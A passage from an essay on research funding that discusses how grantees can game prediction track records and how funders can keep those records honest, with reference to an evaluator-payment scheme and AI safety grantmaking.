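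The group could also register many predictions and advertise only the successes. If each of 20 independent predictions has a 10% chance of coming true by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The record therefore has to include every prediction, and the funder has to count the failures. A group that chooses its own outside forecasters can pick pessimists, whose low forecasts make any success look impressive. The funder should therefore choose the forecasters and score their forecasts too. A group with a bad record can close it, rename the agenda and apply elsewhere, unless funders ask applicants for their earlier records.

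Lightcone Commons, a grant-making platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong, says that few signs of a good grant are reliable and even fewer are hard to game. It keeps records of its evaluators' debates and recommendations so that funders can learn whom to trust. It also pays evaluators 2% of the money that funders allocate to them. The payment rewards good judgement only if funders check how earlier recommendations turned out, and the results of an early idea may take years to appear.

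Some of what funders want can't go into a record. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* favours technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. Any applicant can claim that their work meets this standard, and no test on present systems can confirm it, but the funder can still ask for a prediction that can be tested sooner.

Strict records could also discourage people from leaving a bad project. The Hughes institute let its investigators abandon one line of work for another without penalty, which may partly explain why they did well. A group that fears for its reputation will keep revising a failed agenda to avoid closing its record. Funders can reduce that fear by letting researchers close a record early and start another on the same grant, provided the old one stays public.
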